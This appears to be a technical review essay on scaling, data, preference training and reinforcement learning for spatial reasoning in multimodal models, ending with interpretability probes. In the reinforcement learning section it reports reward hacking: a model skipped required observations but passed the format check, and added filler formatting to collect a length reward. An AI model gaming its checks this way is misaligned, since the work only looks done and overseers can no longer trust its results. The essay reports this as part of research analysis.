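The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the computing used for training, and C₀ is a constant that sets the scale. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. The second term is the loss above that floor. It shrinks as C grows, and β determines how fast. If β is 0.2, ten times the computing cuts this term by 37%, and halving it takes 32 times the computing.

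Researchers also apply the formula to the error rate on a test, with model size or the amount of training data in place of C. A ceiling in the strict sense would then appear as a floor under the error. The trouble is that a floor looks much like a slow decline. Here are two invented curves, one with a floor of 30% and one with none:

| Computing | Error, floor of 30% | Error, no floor |
|---|---|---|
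| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 33.8% | 28.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.5% | 13.1% |

Up to 100 units, the curves stay within two points of each other. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone can move a score by about four points either way, so the difference between the curves would be too small to detect.

Flaws in the test can also keep the measured error rate from falling. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will have an error rate of about 5%. If most questions are easy, all good models will score near the top, and the curve will flatten even if their ability is still growing. A curve that flattens at 95% correct probably means that the test has too few hard questions. A curve that flattens at 50% is more interesting because easy questions are less likely to explain it.

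In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) fitted the floor explicitly. They ran 26 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on four tests that use detailed pictures, varying both the model and the picture size. A third of their fits for reasoning questions had a floor of at least 20% error, but more than half had practically none. They also found that in about 31% of cases, a series of models got a given question right less than 20% of the time across all settings, and the settings using the most compute hardly helped.

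They call this a "cognitive ceiling", which claims too much, because they tested no frontier model. The 20% threshold is also odd, because random guessing among four options gives 25% on average. A lower score suggests that the models tend to pick the same wrong answer, or that the answer key is wrong.

Their fits also show that too short a range can make it impossible to estimate how fast errors fall. For the InternVL family of models, larger pictures typically increased the visual input reaching the language model by a factor of only 1.22. In nine of the twelve fits, the estimated rate at which that input reduces errors ended at the highest value the search allowed, so it reflects the search limit rather than the actual rate.

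### Pictures or blank padding

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. To avoid this, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *More Than Seeing*, in six sizes from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those used for each token). They trained each size twice on the same 325 billion tokens. About a quarter of the material was pictures with captions or surrounding text. One version received the pictures, and the other received blank padding in their place, with the text, its order and the length of each example unchanged.

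The pictures made no difference to how well the models predicted plain text. The fitted curves had the same β (0.198) and nearly the same floor (1.829 and 1.831). On text that came with pictures, the padding models had about 3% more loss, rising to about 8% as computing increased.

Wu and colleagues then gave all the models 15 spatial tests entirely in text, so neither version saw a picture during the tests:

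| Active parameters | Trained with pictures | Trained with padding |
|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| 128 million | 24.3% | 20.7% |
| 340 million | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 590 million | 28.1% | 27.0% |
| 874 million | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion | 44.3% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement came without pictures. The padding models gained about 25 points from size alone, and at the largest size pictures added another four. Those four points are uncertain, because when Wu and colleagues tested the largest pair at 13 stages of training, the average gap was only about two points, and the padding model was slightly ahead at three of the stages.

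Pictures helped most consistently with finding objects in a described scene (2.9 points on average during training), following or working out routes (3.0) and Blocksworld (5.2), a planning task in which the model lists the moves that build a tower. They brought little consistent gain in judging spatial relations, in geometry or in everyday physical knowledge. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first three abilities require a model to keep track of an arrangement and update it, whereas it can often answer the other questions using rules and facts from text. That would fit the idea that sight helps with maps in particular, but they say that the groups overlap and that they have not shown a mechanism.

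Blocksworld also shows how an ability can seem to appear suddenly. The picture-trained models with up to 590 million active parameters solved no towers of 5 to 12 blocks. The next size solved 0.8% and the largest 16.6%. A curve fitted to the first four sizes would have predicted zero at every larger size. Yet the underlying change may have been gradual, because one wrong move ruins a plan. A ten-block tower takes 18 moves, so a model that gets each move right 80% of the time completes about 2% of its plans, and one that gets each move right 90% of the time completes 15%.

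Correct answers did not always come from correct reasoning, either. When Wu and colleagues read 27 correct answers to a small set of problems, they found substantive errors in nine of the derivations. In one, the model took a wrong route through a grid but still named the right destination.

### Why "2.5 billion times more parameters" is not a forecast

With pictures, the error on these spatial tests fell from 84.6% to 55.8% as the models grew 42-fold. If we assume a power law with no floor, the exponent is

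b = ln(84.59/55.75) / ln(3000/71) ≈ 0.1114

Getting from there to 5% error would take a model larger by a factor of

(55.75/5)^(1/0.1114) ≈ 2.5 billion

That is more than 10¹⁸ parameters, and nobody will build a model that large with anything like current technology. The number is almost no evidence that scaling is hopeless, although it looks like strong evidence.

The estimate comes from only two of the six sizes. Between 128 million and 874 million parameters, the exponent was about 0.04, which would imply a factor of more than 10²⁴. Between 874 million and 3 billion, it was about 0.18, which implies a factor of about 600,000. The padding models imply a factor of about 500 billion. The estimate is too unstable to rely on because it changes by 18 orders of magnitude depending on which points we use.

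The calculation also changes only the number of parameters. All six models trained on the same amount of data, and the largest was still improving as it trained on more. Its score rose from 22.6% after 25 billion tokens to 44.3% after 325 billion. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, then go through reinforcement learning, and can reason at length before they answer, but the six models were not scaled up in any of these ways.

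There is also no reason for this error rate to follow a single power law, because it averages results from yes/no questions, multiple choice and complete plans. On one yes/no test about navigation, the smallest models scored 46% and 33%, worse than chance, so they probably failed to give usable answers. Some of the early progress may have come from learning to answer in the right format. Wu and colleagues warn that their fitted trends establish nothing beyond the range they tested, and that they trained each model only once.

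This kind of extrapolation has already misled people. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people rarely write down where things are. Someone posting a photo of two pets writes "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog". The paper estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion web pictures, contain spatial language that matches the picture.

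Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, on whether one object is on, under, left of or right of another. The five versions they list scored between 26% and 31%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. They conclude that reaching human performance on their tests would take an impractical amount of data or parameters.

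That may be right for OpenCLIP trained on web captions, but the flat curve describes only that training recipe. On the same questions, Molmo, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 87.6%, and Qwen2-VL, about the same size, scored 98.3%. The people who wrote Molmo's captions were told to mention the positions of objects. Both models also generate answers instead of matching captions, so the data may not explain the whole difference. In a more controlled experiment on counting, Kamath and colleagues trained one model further on 26,000 examples. Its score rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with the usual mixture, and to 54.4% with more counting questions in the mixture.

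### What eight million spatial questions changed

SenseNova-SI is the largest test of the obvious remedy, which is to write the missing questions. As *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* describes, researchers at SenseTime collected about 4 million existing questions and generated 4.5 million more. They concentrated on changes of viewpoint, because earlier datasets had neglected them. They left the design of the underlying models alone. These are the results for InternVL3-8B:

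| Test | Before | After | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 41.5 | 85.7 | 56.3 |
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| ViewSpatial | 38.7 | 54.7 | 45.6 |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 43.3 | 41.8 |
| 3DSR | 44.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| BLINK | 53.5 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| SITE | 41.1 | 47.7 | 61.9 |
| EmbSpatial | 76.3 | 72.0 | 81.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter model overtook GPT-5 on four of eight tests but still trailed it on the rest. The huge gain on MindCube needs a caveat because the training data included 10,000 MindCube questions, though none of those in the test.

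Model size affected some abilities but not others. A 2-billion-parameter version trained on the same data scored 63.7 on VSI-Bench but only 41.8 on MindCube. The researchers suspect that it is too small to learn changes of viewpoint reliably. If so, a test that increases only the amount of data can show scores leveling off because the model is too small, and someone could mistake this for a limit of the data.

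The gains shrank as the data grew. The researchers say it is unclear whether more data would reach a tipping point where stronger abilities emerge, and they doubt that data alone will lead to human-level performance. Their measurements can't show whether such a tipping point exists, because they stop at eight million questions and it would lie beyond that.

They also checked for shortcuts. Without the pictures, the model still scored 52.5% on MindCube, where guessing gets 33%, so more than a third of its score above chance did not depend on the pictures. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly under every ordering of the options, its score fell from 85.6% to 75.6%, a smaller drop than Gemini 3 Pro's (70.9% to 59.6%). On the debiased version of VSI-Bench it lost about 6 points, compared with 8 for Cambrian-S. Shortcuts therefore inflate the scores but don't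 explain most of the improvement.

Evidence of transfer is mixed, but two results support it. In a separate experiment, training only on matching first-person views with outside views of the same scene also improved the model's performance on mazes, which look nothing like the training pictures. SenseNova-SI trained on at most 16 frames per video but did better with 32 or 64.

*OpenSpatial* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, found less favorable results when it compared the Qwen3-VL version of SenseNova-SI with the original Qwen model. SenseNova-SI's training raised scores by 3 points on VSI-Bench and 6.5 on MMSI-Bench, but lowered them by nearly 10 on BLINK and 7 on RealWorldQA, a test with everyday photographs. The average over eight spatial tests fell from 56.7 to 55.5. *ChainSpace* gives another example of narrow gains. SenseNova-SI correctly answered a chain of questions about a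 route between two rooms, then failed when the question named a different pair of rooms in the same video. This is a single example chosen by the developers of a competing model, but swapping the rooms is an easy and useful test.

### More questions, or more kinds of question?

Returns can diminish without performance approaching a limit. If every doubling of the data adds one point to the score, the first doubling might require 100,000 more questions and the fifth 1.6 million. On a graph with a linear data axis, the curve appears to level off even though each doubling still adds as much as the last.

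With 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the training data, *OpenSpatial* reports averages of 57.6, 58.5, 59.2 and 59.7 over the eight tests. The two full doublings added 0.9 and 0.7 points, and the last step, about a third of a doubling, added 0.5. *OpenSpatial* concludes that further progress requires exponentially larger datasets, but that follows only if the new data resemble the old. Other papers disagree about the shape of the curve. *SSR* (2026) reports that its VSI-Bench score was still rising at the largest dataset size, while *ChainSpace*, which trains on simulated rooms, reports that scores levelled off early.

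The kind of data may matter more than the amount. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that learned to point at, count and locate things in pictures from about 1.5 million examples. The final version averaged 75.4 on seven tests, against 73.7 for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra did better on three of them. When its developers trained the same base model on successively larger collections, the average rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. But when they added examples only from sources already in the collection, the average rose by less than one point. The earlier collections had become more varied as they grew, so plotting the average against the number of examples makes a gain from variety look like a gain from size.

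That may be why the spatial datasets give such slow gains. *Holi-Spatial* (2026) points out that datasets with millions of questions mostly come from only a few thousand 3D room scans. A developer can double the number of questions without adding any new rooms.

Combining these studies into one curve would be hard. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) surveyed training sets of 7,600 to 12 million examples and found that the studies use different scoring rules and error tolerances. It also cautions that success with better data does not rule out an effect of the model's design. For example, *SpatialMind* beat SenseNova-SI on VSI-Bench by feeding the language model features from a network that reconstructs scenes in 3D.

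### Where larger models do worse

Larger models sometimes make more errors than smaller ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open models from four families, question by question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, a smaller model clearly beat a larger one from its own family on some type of question. The rate was highest on the BLINK benchmark, at 14%. On BLINK's questions about combining several views, which test something close to what a map requires, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the 32-billion-parameter version by nearly 23 points.

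These reversals are weak evidence that size itself does harm. Models in a family can also differ in their training data and vision encoders. Saxena and colleagues switched off reasoning. They also chose the 375 cases for their large gaps, so some will be flukes. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and question type, accuracy rose and fell with size rather than falling steadily.

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) found little relationship between model size and scores on tests of conservation, the understanding that, for instance, pouring water into a taller glass leaves the amount unchanged. Across 112 models with 1 to 76 billion parameters, size explained only 2% of the variation in scores. It explained 24% on control tasks where the amount really does change. Larger models seem to have become better at answering "it changed", which is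 right on the control tasks but wrong on the conservation tasks. As with OpenCLIP, the lack of improvement with size shows that the training these models share does not teach the skill, but not whether different training would.

### Successive frontier models on the same tests

The most direct check would be to run each new frontier model on one fixed set of spatial tests for several years. Nobody seems to have published such a series up to the models of late 2026. The SenseNova-SI researchers provide a short one, with two versions of Gemini Pro released about five months apart in 2025:

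| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 57.6 | 70.9 | 94.5 |
| 3DSR | 59.3 | 68.9 | 95.7 |
| MMSI-Bench | 38.0 | 45.2 | 97.2 |
| EmbSpatial | 78.8 | 84.3 | 90.3 |
| SITE | 57.1 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| BLINK | 73.5 | 76.0 | 95.7 |
| VSI-Bench | 53.6 | 52.5 | 79.2 |

Six of the seven scores rose, and MindCube's rose by 13 points. The VSI-Bench score fell slightly, so someone who followed only that test would have concluded that progress had stopped. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions researchers wrote by hand, the gap to human performance was still 52 points.

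Two versions are too few to fit a curve. Google also doesn't publish how much larger the newer model is, or what else changed in its training, so we cannot plot the scores against compute. The series measures a company's progress, which can come from better data, new training methods and longer reasoning all at once. That progress can be much faster than the gains from size alone, as with OpenAI's ninefold rise on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness between July and November 2026.

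## Measuring what preference training and reinforcement learning add

Some of the gain between successive Gemini models may have come from training after the next-token stage. Researchers can measure the effect of such training in open models by running the same spatial test before and after each kind. Most models in the spatial studies so far are small, with 1 to 11 billion parameters.

### How preference training works

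A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which *HII-DPO* (2026) also uses for questions about images:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If both answers have the same score, the rater should pick each half the time. If answer a scores two points more than answer b, the rater should pick a about 88% of the time.

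The developers then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(new model, starting model)

The KL term measures how far preference training has moved the model's probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving them. *S2H-DPO* (2026) explains that this penalty prevents overfitting to the preference data. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

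### What the raters know

Suppose an agent has walked through a flat and someone asks it where the lamp is. It produces two answers for a rater to compare, "behind you on the left, beside the sofa" and "behind you, probably on the right". A rater who sees only the agent's current view can't tell which is true, and may well choose the more detailed one. Thousands of such choices would teach the model what a convincing description sounds like, but would give it no information about where objects are.

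This argument holds for raters who don't know the layout. A rater with a floor plan of the flat would pick the true answer, and the same formula would then reward knowledge of the layout. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Scaling and Beyond* about ordinary next-token training, whose loss contains no explicit signal about spatial layout.

True labels aren't always enough, either. If the lamp is on the left in 80% of the training pictures, a model can prefer the correct answer 80% of the time without using the pictures. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes this problem for questions about microscope slides and solves it by pairing each slide with another that has the opposite finding. A spatial test could ask the same question about two pictures, one with the lamp on the left and one with it on the right. A model that ignores the pictures would then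 be correct only half the time.

### Rewards from a measured room

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program that checks the model's output against a known answer. That answer can come from a simulator or a 3D scan of a real room. The reward then depends on things the model can't currently see, so the objection about plausible descriptions no longer applies.

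Most of the spatial studies use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the program gives each answer a reward rᵢ. The method then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. This is one reason why sparse rewards hinder learning on hard spatial tasks, a problem that the survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also raises.

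Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared three kinds of training on the same models. They generated more than 100,000 questions from 3D scans of rooms, then tested two Qwen2-VL models on VSI-Bench:

| Training | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 23.9 | 32.6 |
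| Supervised training on correct answers | 29.6 | 38.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 40.7 |

Liao and colleagues made each preference pair by changing a correct answer into a wrong one, without human ratings. The pairs therefore contained the same measured facts that the other two methods used, so this result doesn't prove that preferences carry no spatial information. Liao and colleagues suspect that the pairs were badly constructed.

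The gain from reinforcement learning is also concentrated in certain tasks. For the smaller model, 93% of it came from the four tasks with numerical answers. Counting rose from 21.4 to 53.6 and absolute distance from 3.4 to 29.0, while judging directions rose by only three points. VSI-Bench's counting questions are open to shortcuts, so this result should be checked by testing the model without the videos. A version that had to describe what it saw before answering had a lower average score (31.2) but scored 41.8 on directions, up from 27.7.

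The model also learned to exploit its rewards. It was told to write down its observations before the answer, but it sometimes left them out and still passed the automated format check. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, the model added extra formatting marks. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether the reasoning used the room than one that checks the answer against the room's measurements.

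### Drawing a map before answering

Wang and colleagues tried to train the map itself. They used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 10,000 training examples, many with a correct map and a written chain of reasoning. They then tested the model on 1,050 MindCube questions, where guessing scores about a third:

| Training | Correct answers | Maps with every relation right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | – |
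| Supervised, answers only | 52.7% | – |
| Supervised, map then answer | 54.3% | 45.5% |
| Supervised, map, reasoning, answer | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with map and reasoning | 50.9% | 6.7% |

The model improved by 23.5 points in total. Supervised training on answers alone contributed almost 15 of those points, and reinforcement learning contributed 3.5. Some of the gain from supervised training may come from shortcuts, since SenseNova-SI scored well above chance on MindCube without the pictures.

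Reinforcement learning improved the answers without improving the maps. The share of fully correct maps stayed at 35.3%, and a looser measure of map quality fell slightly. The model may have become better at reasoning from an imperfect map, or it may have relied on the map less. Altering an entry in the written map, as suggested for Astra's notes, would help show which.

The gain was also uneven across settings. In the Among setting, which requires combining views, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.2%. In the Rotation setting, it fell from 36.5% to 29.5%, below the untrained model's 34.0%. Rotation was the easy setting for GPT-5, so a model can improve on the harder part of a spatial test and still do badly on the easier part.

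Wang and colleagues also report a version that reached 70.7% when the training maps always listed objects in a fixed spatial order, such as clockwise. They point out that a model can exploit this predictable order without understanding the layout, and they treat 61.3% as their main result.

### Street navigation under new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on routes through real streets. The model, Llama-3.2-Vision with 11 billion parameters, had to follow written directions past landmarks such as restaurants. Both kinds of training started from the same model, which had already had some supervised training, and used the same amount of compute.

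During training, the model chose its turns from compass words such as "northeast". In one test, it had to use "left" and "right" instead. With street images, the share of correct steps in this test rose from 35.7% to 45.0% after reinforcement learning but fell to 2.5% after further supervised training. With text descriptions, it rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% after further supervised training.

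Ignorance of the streets can't explain a score as low as 1.3%. The supervised model probably kept answering with compass words, which would count as wrong even when they gave the right direction. So this test measures how rigidly a model sticks to its training format more than it measures spatial knowledge.

Another test kept the rules but moved from New York to other cities. Success rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with supervised training. This is the largest transfer to new places in any of these experiments, though the percentages appear to represent 3, 14 and 2 successes out of 18 routes. The model also has little need for a map, because the directions specify each turn and it only has to recognise the landmarks and keep track of which way it is facing.

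The title overstates the case against supervised training. When Chu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without any supervised stage in a card game, every run failed because the model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that had already overfitted.

### Preference pairs that did help

In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) gained much more from preference pairs than Liao and colleagues did. They noticed that a model could choose correctly between "left" and "right", then switch to "behind" when that word was added as a third option. In 55 extreme cases, adding a spatial word lowered accuracy by 98 points, while adding an unrelated word such as "violin" lowered it by 17.

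One study trained nine open models with DPO on pictures of a single pair of objects, a torus and a pyramid, and left the vision part of each model unchanged. It balanced the preference pairs so that no direction word or answer letter won more often than another. Across six sets of four-option questions, average accuracy rose from 27.8% to 62.1%. A question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 24 orders of the options. The models also improved by seven points on questions about "on" and "under", which they hadn't trained on.

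Training mostly brought out an ability the model already had. In the extreme cases, probes could read the correct relation from the network's activity almost every time, even when the model gave the wrong answer. Supervised training on the same material did about as well as DPO, so the benefit did not depend on preference training.

Both experiments directly compare models before and after preference training, but both teams wrote their preference pairs from known positions, so neither measures how human raters' preferences affect spatial ability. Testing that would require giving the same spatial questions to versions of an open model saved before and after the human-preference stage. Until someone runs this test on models of different sizes, the claim that preference training reduces spatial ability or leaves it unchanged rests on an argument about incentives rather than a measurement.

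### A new ability, or one brought out?

A common way to tell is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it gets a question right with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 64, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training raises the score on a single try from 5% to 96%, it may therefore have made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

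Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and mathematics with pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but models without it caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries before reinforcement learning than after it. During one training run, the score on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, picks out reasoning that the model already had and narrows its range. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, let it solve new problems.

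Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) disagree, at least about spatial tasks, in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* They argue that mathematics and code are common in training data, so a model can already produce the right solutions before reinforcement learning, but that finding a route through a picture of a maze is different. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 4,700 mazes whose solutions took at most five moves, and gave partial credit for correct opening moves so that the model could still learn from failed attempts.

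For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the calculated chance that a program would find the route within 1,024 tries if it were given the number of moves but not the maze, and never reversed direction.

| Moves | Untrained, 1 try | Untrained, 1,024 tries | Trained, 1 try | Trained, 1,024 tries | Blind guessing, 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 17% | 29.9% | 100% | 100% |
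| 5 | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 100% | 96% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 41% | 65% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 30% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Shen and colleagues call the five-move result decisive evidence of new behaviour. The behaviour certainly changed, but the untrained model scored far below chance. It must have kept repeating certain wrong answers, perhaps of the wrong length, and part of the effect of training may have been to stop this. A fairer baseline would be the untrained model's score after it has seen a few solved mazes.

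The scores on a single try are better evidence that the model learned something. At five moves, the trained model is right 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a blind guess. At six moves it is right 0.5% of the time, which is still about five times the rate for a blind guess. But if each move had stayed as reliable as in the five-move mazes, the model would have solved about 4.5% of the six-move mazes. A general method for reading mazes shouldn't lose this much accuracy one move past the training range, although the longer mazes also had more turns.

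The many-attempts comparison doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of hitting the right answer within eight tries. Yue and colleagues removed such questions from their visual tests for this reason. They also read the reasoning behind a sample of rare successes and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Spatial versions of the test should ask for something that is hard to guess, such as the coordinates of a dozen objects.

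Even if Yue and colleagues are right, bringing out an ability can matter a great deal for a lasting map. When a model makes 64 attempts at a mathematics problem, somebody can check which one worked. An agent that updates its map as it leaves a room usually gets one attempt and has no answer key. It therefore needs each update to be more reliable, whether or not the untrained model could have got it right after many attempts.

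### Do the gains carry over?

Shen and colleagues also tested their maze-trained model on real maps. MapBench scores a route by dividing its length by the length of the shortest one. The model's score on hiking trails improved from 2.29 to 1.47, which is impressive for a model trained only on tiny mazes, but its score on city maps barely changed (1.93 to 1.91). On long questions about transit maps, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 7.5%, so the model still got more than nine in ten wrong.

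Liao and colleagues left two of VSI-Bench's eight tasks out of training. Route planning improved by 2 points in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one, perhaps because it uses the judgments of direction that the models had been trained to make. The score for recalling the order in which objects appeared stayed the same in the smaller model and fell by a point in the larger one. A persistent map needs something close to this memory of when objects were visible, and rewarding the models for answers about distances and counts did not improve it.

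Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always carry over to new kinds of questions after training. *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 63.0 to 68.7 on the spatial test SAT. On questions unlike its training data, the model stayed accurate when it answered directly but did worse when it reasoned step by step. A tester should therefore try both ways of answering before concluding that a gain doesn't carry over.

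A better final score also doesn't always show what improved. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision and reasoning separately and found that neither improved steadily from the base model through instruction training to reinforcement learning, although the benchmark scores went up. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding only correct answers pushed a model towards shortcuts on spatial questions. It recommends first teaching the model to tie each step of its reasoning to a region of the picture.

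The hardest transfer is from questions about supplied pictures to questions about pictures gathered along a path. In Liu and colleagues' tests, spatial training hardly helped models with the gathered pictures. The models' developers trained them in different ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

A cleaner test would train copies of one model on supervised answers, preference pairs or simulator rewards, using the same rooms and computing budget for each. If training used four photographs per room, the test should include new rooms with four photographs, the training rooms from new positions, and new rooms with eight or sixteen photographs. A model that has learned to combine views should benefit from the extra photographs, while one that has learned the format of four-photograph questions will probably do worse with sixteen.

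## Looking for a map inside the network

A model that combines four photographs into one layout must represent that layout somewhere in its internal activity, at least while it answers. The tests so far infer this from the model's answers. Researchers who can read the internal activity can look for the layout directly, and they can also change that activity and see whether the answers change to match.

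### Reading a position with a probe

The lists of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer are its activity. Suppose a model processes the names of thousands of cities and we record the activity at the end of each name. A linear probe looks for a table of weights W and a constant b such that

position ≈ W · activity + b

Each coordinate is then a weighted sum of the activity plus a constant. If place i has activity hᵢ and true position yᵢ, a common method chooses the W and b that minimise

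Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − (W hᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term penalises errors and the second keeps the weights small. The network itself does not change. Researchers usually report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

The probe also learns, so a good score may reflect the probe more than the network. A large model's activity may contain 8,192 numbers, so with only 8,000 cities, a probe without the λ term could fit any positions exactly, including invented ones. The score must therefore come from places the probe did not train on.

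Holding out groups of related examples together, rather than single examples, often helps. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies pictures of construction hazards, keeps both pictures of a matched pair on the same side of the train-test split so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a scene. *SpatialProbe* (2026) trains its probes on objects and shapes that never appear in its test questions.

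Another control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

We learn little about the network from a probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones. A probe can also score well merely by detecting where in a sequence the activity comes from, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) warns. For example, an agent tends to be farther from its starting point after 20 steps than after two, so a probe could partly predict distance by reading only the step number.

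### Changing the activity

Even a perfect reading shows only that the information is available, and later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers change the network's activity while keeping the input the same, then run the remaining layers.

Suppose a probe's output places an agent at the north door. Researchers can add a vector to the model's activations to shift that output to the south door, then ask the model for directions to the kitchen. If the model now gives the route from the south door, later layers use that position. A random vector of the same size serves as a control, because any large disturbance can change an answer. Researchers can also replace activations with those from a different input, a method that *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls an interchange intervention.

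A probe can read information from a model's internal activity even when editing that activity doesn't change what the model does. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), a probe could read which of an agent's tool calls depended on which. Replacing the activity changed what a probe read in later layers, but the agent still made the same tool call. An edit may also have no effect because it was made in the wrong layer. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied agents built on five model families and found that a probe could read the relevant signal well before the layer where editing it changed the agent's action.

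### The Othello board, 2022–2023

The best-known early result comes from Othello-GPT, the small network trained only on lists of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

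Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained copy of the network. A small nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained copy. The researchers then edited the network's activity to flip one disc on the represented board, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

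*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they looked for each disc's colour, whereas the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was 99.6% accurate in the best layer, while one for colours reached only 75%. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so its colour depends on ownership and turn together, in a way that no weighted sum of the two can capture.

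Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcut.

### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, extended the search from board games to ordinary language models. They ran nearly 40,000 place names through Meta's Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. With the 70-billion-parameter version, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. With the smallest version, R² for New York City was only 0.22. Probes also predicted dates, such as the year a historical figure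 died (R² of 0.84).

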